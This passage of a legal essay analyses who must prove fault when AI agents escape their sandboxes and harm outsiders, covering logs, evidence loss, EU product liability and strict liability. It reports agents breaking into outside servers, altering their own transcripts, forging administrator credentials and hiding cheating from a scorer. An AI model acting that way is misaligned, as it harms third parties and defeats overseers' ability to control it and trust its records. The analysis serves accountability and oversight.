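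The UN and German rules do not cover a Level 2 system like McGee's Autopilot, because the law treats the human as the driver whenever such a system is in use. The rules therefore leave out the cases where people are most likely to dispute who had control.

### Applying this to AI agents

A developer could keep a similar record for AI agents. It would show who started each run, what permissions they gave it, when the agent asked for approval and who answered, when each alert reached a person and when that person opened it, when someone ordered a stop, and when the agent stopped. After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had a decision to make, and they returned control to the agents by advising that the run could continue. Proving the third and fourth facts, whether a person permitted the crossing and whether anyone could have stopped it, depends on this kind of record.

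The developer should not be the only party holding the record. The victims in Florida recovered the snapshot only because the police had kept the wreck's computers for five years and a hacker, Greentheonly, knew how to read them. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not do the same with a new crash. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, the professor who testified in the *Bookout* case, described another copy on a small memory card behind the dashboard, which can hold data going back to the day of purchase. He advised victims of serious crashes to make sure that nobody touches the computer.

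A company attacked by an AI agent has no equivalent of a wrecked car to examine, because the transcripts are on the developer's machines. A hash chain would not help if the developer said, as Tesla did, that it could not find the file. An outsider would need to hold the records themselves, perhaps encrypted so that it could open them only with a court's permission. Storing such large transcripts would be expensive, so the duty to deposit records might begin with the handover log and the transcripts of runs that set off an alert. Fortune (2018) quoted Jim Hall, a former NTSB chairman, as saying that legislation might be needed to protect investigators' access to car data, as it already does for aircraft recorders.

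Courts should also be sceptical when a developer names an employee as the supervisor. Vasquez had one car to watch, and 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection and the crash. If 700 agents each take one action a minute, a lone supervisor has less than a tenth of a second for each action. A court should ask what that person could see, how long they had to act, and whether they had the authority and the means to stop the agents. If the task was impossible, the supervisor's presence doesn't show that a human had control, and it may be evidence against whoever decided that one person was enough.

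A car has one driver's seat, and a recorder can show at any moment whether the person in it or the software is steering, but an AI agent has no equivalent seat. One team may write the agent's instructions, another may run the sandbox and a third may answer the alerts, while other agents assign it work. A log with a single field for "human" or "machine" would be nearly useless. The log would have to identify the person or agent behind each permission and each order.

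A crash also triggers the recorder to save its data. The agents at Hugging Face triggered no similar save at OpenAI, which connected them to the break-in more than a week after it began. Deleting old records after a fixed period is therefore riskier for AI than for cars. Anthropic noticed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. Under Germany's six-month rule, the record of that incident would already have been deleted.

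Unlike a car, an AI agent may try to edit the record of its own actions. OpenAI's agents altered some of their transcripts and forged administrator credentials, so a handover log on a machine they could reach might have shown approvals that no human gave. The log must be stored where the agents cannot write to it, and a person's approval should require something an agent cannot copy, such as a physical security key.

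## Who should have to prove it

The victim of an AI agent has to build much of their case from evidence that the developer controls. A court can reduce this disadvantage by ordering the developer to hand over more evidence, penalising it for evidence it has lost, or making it prove some of the facts.

### What OpenAI has let outsiders see

State governments can demand documents before they sue, but California says it got very little from OpenAI. Its Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described some incidents in general terms. The complaint rests on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they believe an allegation but have no first-hand knowledge of it.

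OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had worked with Bonta's office to share information and would continue to. The state served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued seven weeks later. Companies often need months to review that much material, which gives OpenAI some support. But OpenAI would not need months to list the incidents it already knew about, and the state says it refused to do so.

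Alabama's subpoena demanded the names and details of every employee involved in training the model and of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A claimant trying to prove that the company was warned would start with those people. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama also defined the incident by OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August. OpenAI therefore could not narrow the demand by editing the post.

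The researchers from METR and Redwood saw far more than California did, but on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and added one of their seven questions, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out several matters a claimant would want to know about, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

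Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They relied on OpenAI's assurances for some points, such as that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical steps were missing from the days between 26 June and 6 July. They also gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30. A court could order OpenAI to produce the private report and have an employee repeat the company's assurances under oath.

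OpenAI did not have to let the researchers in, and it twice invited them back to fill gaps they had found. But the report does not cover OpenAI's staff, and a court should not treat that omission as a finding in the staff's favour.

### Good reasons for holding evidence back

Some of the evidence claimants want, such as how OpenAI trained the research model, would be valuable to OpenAI's competitors. In California, a company can keep a trade secret out of court unless this would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In a 1992 case about the rubber formula for a tyre, a California appeals court held that an opponent must show that it needs the secret to prove part of its case. Under that test, the victim of a break-in should easily get records of the agent's instructions and actions, but would need a better reason to see the training methods. A judge can also control who reads the material, as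 when Toyota's opponents studied its code in a guarded room.

Lawyer–client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An alert does not become privileged because an engineer forwards it to the company's lawyer, although the engineer's covering message might be privileged.

The security objection is mainly a reason not to publish the transcripts. They contain stolen credentials and working methods of attack, and some of the flaws may still be open. A judge could keep the transcripts under seal and have a neutral expert remove any passwords that still work. OpenAI can also fairly object to the volume of material, because it launched tens of thousands of agents. A sensible court order would begin with the settings, the alert records, staff messages about those alerts, and the transcripts of agents that touched the victim's systems.

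### When a developer loses evidence

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI's duty probably began no later than 20 July, when it concluded that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general sent OpenAI a list of 11 kinds of material to keep, including employees' safety complaints, records of earlier break-ins and any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves. The list also covered everything about the research model, which probably includes the deactivated model itself. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for destroying or losing evidence (spoliation). The duty exists without such a letter, but the letter would make it hard for OpenAI to claim later that it had not known what to keep.

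In federal court, Rule 37(e) applies to lost electronic records if the company had a duty to keep them, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace them. The penalty depends on what the judge finds.

| What the judge finds | What the judge may do |
|---|---|
| The loss has harmed the other side's case | Order what is needed to repair the harm, such as paying costs or letting the jury hear about the loss |
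| The company acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation" | Presume that the records were unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the company |

An adverse inference requires intent. Some federal courts used to allow one for negligence, but since a 2015 amendment even gross negligence is not enough. Tesla had to pay only legal expenses at this stage for its handling of its missing crash data, because the judge found negligence and not bad faith.

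An AI agent could delete the evidence itself. The agents in OpenAI's test were trying to hide their cheating from a scorer, and nobody has suggested that they meant to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Even if they had, Rule 37(e) concerns a party's intent, and a judge would probably not treat an agent's aim as the company's. The victim would do better to argue that a developer fails to take reasonable steps to preserve records if it knows its agents tamper with them and still stores them within the agents' reach. That argument could win the victim some remedy, but not an adverse inference.

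California's rules are more flexible. A judge can fine a party, exclude its evidence or treat a disputed fact as proved. The statute does not require intent for these sanctions, though judges usually keep the harshest ones for deliberate or repeated misconduct. If a party wilfully suppressed evidence, jurors may also hold that against it. The statute protects a company whose system deleted data during routine, good-faith operation. But in 2023, in a case where a school district's system had automatically erased a video, an appeals court held that this protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable.

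Under either set of rules, a court would find it hard to punish OpenAI for replacing its software service on 6 July, even if the storage OpenAI says it kept turned out to be incomplete. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over part of its own network, but few companies expect a lawsuit over a break-in to their own systems. Punishment might be easier to justify if someone at OpenAI already knew that agents were using other people's passwords.

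### One break-in under four rules

The burden of proof matters a great deal once evidence is gone, as an invented case shows. A developer's agent is writing software in a sandbox. One night somebody enters a delivery company's server with a stolen password and deletes six months of records, which cost $400,000 to rebuild. The login records lead back to the developer's network, and the delivery company complains ten days later. Nobody suspends the developer's automatic deletion of old files, which on the thirtieth day erases the second half of the agent's transcript and all the alert records. The surviving first half includes an instruction to stay in the sandbox and ends two hours before the break-in.

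Under the ordinary rule, the delivery company has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss. It can probably show that the agent broke in, because the login records and the timing support this. It cannot show whether an alert reached anyone, because the developer let the relevant records expire. A federal judge could let jurors hear about the missing records, but could tell them to assume the records would have hurt the developer's case only if the developer had let them expire intentionally. If the remaining evidence is evenly balanced, the developer wins, partly because it failed to keep those records.

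The delivery company might instead rely on *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself. In the classic case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The malfunction doctrine allows a similar inference that a product was defective. *Res ipsa* applies only if the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and the victim did not bring it about. If a claim meets these conditions in California, the court will find the defendant negligent unless it produces some evidence that it took care. In most other states, jurors may infer negligence but don't have to.

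Whether agents ordinarily escape through negligence depends on how many developers are careless as well as on how much carelessness adds to the risk. Suppose careless developers lose control in one run out of 1,000 and careful ones in one out of 10,000. If careless developers account for 50,000 of every million runs, they cause 50 escapes and the careful ones cause 95. Only about a third of escapes would then involve negligence, so inferring negligence from an escape would be wrong more often than right. If careless developers account for 200,000 runs, they cause 200 of 280 escapes, or 71 per cent, and the inference is sound. Nobody has reliable figures for the share of careless developers or for how much carelessness adds to the risk. OpenAI has argued publicly that every major lab has this problem, which would help the company here because it suggests that careful developers have escapes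 too.

The control requirement of *res ipsa* is a smaller obstacle. When a test belongs partly to another firm, as with Anthropic and Irregular, a victim could cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). In that case, a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused the injury. The California Supreme Court let him use *res ipsa* against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious, which in effect made them explain what had happened.

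A legislature could go further by creating a rebuttable presumption. Once the victim traces the break-in to the developer's systems, the court presumes that the developer was careless. A weak presumption disappears as soon as the developer offers some evidence of care, so an engineer's testimony that staff were watching the alerts that night might be enough. Under a strong presumption, the developer has to persuade the jury that it was careful. With half the logs gone and the evidence evenly balanced, the delivery company would now win.

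Under strict liability, the delivery company would have to prove only that the developer's agent deleted the records and what the deletion cost, not that the developer was careless. The missing logs would matter only if the developer claimed that someone else, such as a thief using its network, had deleted the records.

### What each rule does to logging

The choice of rule also affects what evidence will exist in the next case. Suppose there are 100 break-ins, each costing a victim $400,000, and complete logs would show carelessness in 60 of them. Suppose also that without logs, victims could prove carelessness in 10 under the ordinary rule, and juries would infer it in 50 under *res ipsa*. The table shows the total the developer would pay.

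| Rule | Developer keeps complete logs | Developer keeps none |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof by the victim | $24 million | $4 million |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* | $24 million | $20 million |
| Presumption the developer must disprove | $24 million | $40 million |
| Strict liability | $40 million | $40 million |

Good records cost this developer $20 million under ordinary proof but save it $16 million under a strong presumption, because it can use them in 40 of the cases to prove that it took care. Under strict liability, records don't change what the developer pays, so it can write an honest account of its mistakes without paying more, as long as nobody can also claim punitive damages. Developers have other reasons to keep logs, such as finding bugs, so the real effects would be smaller than these figures.

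The presumption works best when a developer has to decide whether to keep logs before it knows what they will show. After a break-in, an engineer who reads a damning transcript knows that the company will lose whether or not it keeps the transcript, and will be tempted to delete it if it would also support punitive damages. The penalty for deliberately destroying logs therefore has to be worse than losing the case, and having an outsider hold a copy is safer still.

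Rule 37(e) also covers only records that a company had and lost, not records it never made. The developer in the invented case could face a sanction for letting its alert records expire, while one that had never recorded any alerts would face none. A presumption should apply to both developers, because otherwise the safest policy will be to record as little as possible.

### The European Union's rules

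The European Union has combined strict liability with presumptions in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer pay for the harm that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer took every care. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a defect in an AI agent could be almost as hard to prove as negligence. Articles 9 and 10 are meant to make the claimant's case easier to prove.

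Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and take trade secrets into account. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help when transcripts run to millions of words. Defendants can get evidence from claimants in a similar way.

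Article 10 contains the presumptions.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective |
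| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| The claimant faces excessive difficulty, for example because of technical complexity, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce the logs after all and show that a customer told the agent to delete the files, or prove that a failed disk had destroyed the files an hour earlier. The directive's articles do not specify how convincing the rebuttal must be, so national courts will have to decide.

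The presumption for difficult cases helps claimants more in some countries than in others. A US claimant who shows that a defect is likely has already met the usual civil standard, but German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so the presumption helps claimants there substantially. The European Justice Forum, which represents business groups, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the Article 10 presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

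The directive would not help the delivery company, because only natural persons can claim, either themselves or through someone who takes over their rights, such as an insurer. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The company could not claim for six months of business records, though its owner could claim for family photographs kept on the same server. Merely copying somebody's private data is not on the list either.

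Hugging Face could not have used the directive, since it is a company and the attack came too early. A claim over an unreleased model may also fail, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially for the first time in the Union, so a developer that tests a research model only on American servers would have a good defence. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. After the incidents of 2026, few developers could plausibly make that argument about an agent leaving its sandbox.

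The directive also deals poorly with missing logs. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a developer could argue that a deleted transcript is no longer at its disposal, so it has not failed to disclose anything. In the claim over the photographs, the owner would then have to rely on another presumption, such as the one for obvious malfunctions, which may well cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server. If another law required the developer to keep logs, the owner could also argue that it broke a mandatory safety rule, but the court would have to accept that the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage.

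The new directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products released after that date, so neither the old directive nor the new one applied to products released on the day itself. The EU corrected this in May. Each member state must also pass its own law by 9 December. Germany did so in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), and Hungary in December 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, France and Spain had not begun by the end of 2025, and Italy had published no draft. Where a country is late, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

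A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 draft AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses like the delivery company bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so if an agent attacks a company in Europe, the company mostly has to rely on ordinary national law.

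### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Under the English rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, decided in the 1860s, anyone who keeps something on their land that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at their own risk. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir had run through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the mill owner had to pay even though he had not known that the shafts connected with the mine. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the reservoir with an AI sandbox. Later judges limited the rule to types of harm the defendant could have foreseen, even if the way the harm came about was unforeseeable. The rule would still help a victim of a hacking test, because a developer who doesn't know which flaw hacking agents will use can foresee that they might hack someone.

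The blog post argues that English courts are unlikely to extend the rule to AI, because most of the known incidents could support a negligence claim and judges will see no gap in the law. But the post also concedes that a claimant may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. Negligence law still leaves a gap for victims who cannot get that evidence.

US courts impose strict liability for activities that remain very dangerous even when people take care and that are not in common use. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), the California Supreme Court applied it to a pest exterminator whose poison gas had leaked from a basement and injured someone elsewhere in the building. Running hacking agents with their safeguards off is reasonably comparable to using the gas, but asking a chatbot to book a train is not, because it is neither very dangerous nor rare. Strict liability also covers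 wild animals. In the interview with Tucker, Nelson blamed the tiger's owner for leaving the cage unlocked, but in most US states the owner would have to pay even if the cage had been locked.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made the fullest argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He points out that under negligence law, a developer is liable only if it skipped a precaution that a careful company would have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, a developer can take every known precaution, cause great harm and owe nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne also questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Weil would also allow punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, since no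 court could collect compensation after a real one. A jury would then have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts disagree enormously about that.

Strict liability also affects how often developers do dangerous things. Suppose a hacking test has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $20 million of damage even when the developer is careful, so the expected damage is $20,000. If the test is worth $5,000 to the developer, the developer will run it under a negligence rule, because a careful developer never pays for the damage. Under strict liability, the developer will drop the test because it would have to pay for any damage.

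The best objection to strict liability is that it would also stop some valuable tests. In the same example, a test that reveals a dangerous flaw might be worth $5,000 to the developer and $1 million to everyone else. The developer wouldn't run it, because they would have to pay for all the harm but would receive little of the benefit. A government could respond by paying for some tests or by providing a secure place to run them.

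Strict liability also does not deter a company that would go bankrupt before paying, and insurers may not cover the largest risks. Strict liability may leave out the most common kind of harm too. The American rule traditionally covers injury and damage to physical property, and a court might not count copied files as either. Some politicians want to move in the opposite direction from Weil, and AI labs may too. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers that the labs were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed.

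Strict liability makes most sense for tests in which a developer deliberately removes safeguards from a model that can attack other people's systems. The developer chooses the time, place and number of agents, and the victim has no part in the test. When customers direct ordinary agents, fault is often divided between several people, and strict liability would make the developer pay for a lot of harm that it could not control.

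### Dividing the burden

For those agents, a court or legislature can divide the burden of proof between the parties. California's Evidence Code normally requires each party to prove the facts that its own claim or defence depends on. When judges consider an exception, they look at which party knows about the fact, which party can get the evidence, how probable the fact is and what result would be best if nobody can prove it. Across the five facts of a loss of control, these considerations do not all favour putting the burden on the same party.

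| Fact | Who should have to prove it in a civil case |
|---|---|
| Someone set a limit | The developer should produce the instructions and settings. If it cannot, the court should hold it to any limit it announced in public. |
| The system crossed the limit | The victim should trace the break-in to the developer's systems. The developer should then have to prove that its agent was not responsible. |
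| No person directed or permitted the crossing | The developer, whenever it relies on this. It can question its staff and search their messages. |
| Those responsible did not or could not stop it | The developer should prove which alerts its staff received and what they did about them. |
| The crossing caused the harm | The victim, which has the damaged system and knows what it cost to repair. |

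A California case supports putting the burden of proof for the fourth fact on the developer. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that has nobody watching its agents similarly deprives the victim of a witness. California courts have used this reasoning sparingly, and the motel had broken a statute, so a victim of an AI agent could not count on a court applying it.

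In the invented case, the delivery company would prove that the break-in came from the developer's network and cost $400,000. The developer could use the surviving half of the transcript to show its limit. Without the alert records, it would probably fail to prove that staff had responded properly. If it had kept the records and they showed that an engineer had cut the agent's connection within seconds of the first alert, it might well win.

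The victim should still have to prove the first step, because developers need protection from false accusations. A thief could send an attack through a developer's network, or a company could blame an AI agent for its own technician's mistake. Most real victims could meet this requirement with a login record that leads to the developer or a stolen password that turns up in its files. The burden of proof on the fourth fact should also return to the victim if the developer hands over complete records that its agents could not have altered. This would reward good logging and spare a well-run company from having to disprove every suspicion.

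Small developers would find such records expensive to keep, so a legislature could limit the duty to agents that can reach other people's systems.

A state seeking a civil penalty should get less help proving its case than a private victim, because the penalty is a punishment and a state can use subpoenas before it sues. If California sought a penalty for an unreported loss of control, it should still have to persuade the court that no person had directed the agent. But it would be fair to require the developer to first name anyone who gave the agent its order or approved it. If the developer named nobody and its records showed no such order, the state would have strong evidence that no person had directed the agent, which it could hardly prove without the developer's answer.

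### Why criminal cases are different

None of these shifts should apply in a criminal trial, and in the United States most of them could not. The Supreme Court held in 1970 that the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In 1979 it held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of an act. So Congress could not make a developer prove that it had not "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's servers.

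The reason is that a mistake can do more harm in a criminal court. A civil court that wrongly blames a developer makes one company pay damages that another should have paid, but an engineer wrongly convicted after their account appears in a log may go to prison, as some of the Post Office's subpostmasters did.

Prosecutors also need a presumption less. They can get search warrants, and a company, unlike a person, cannot withhold its records by claiming that they would incriminate it. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. That penalty is a much stronger deterrent than an adverse inference, though both require proof of intent.

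Tucker reported that Kash Patel, the FBI's director, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, and nobody alleges that OpenAI did that. The remaining obstacle is what the records would show. If half the logs were missing from a criminal case, the gap would usually help the defence, because it would leave room for doubt about who knew what. Prosecutors could show that someone had deleted the logs on purpose and invite jurors to draw a conclusion from that, but the judge could not require them to do so.
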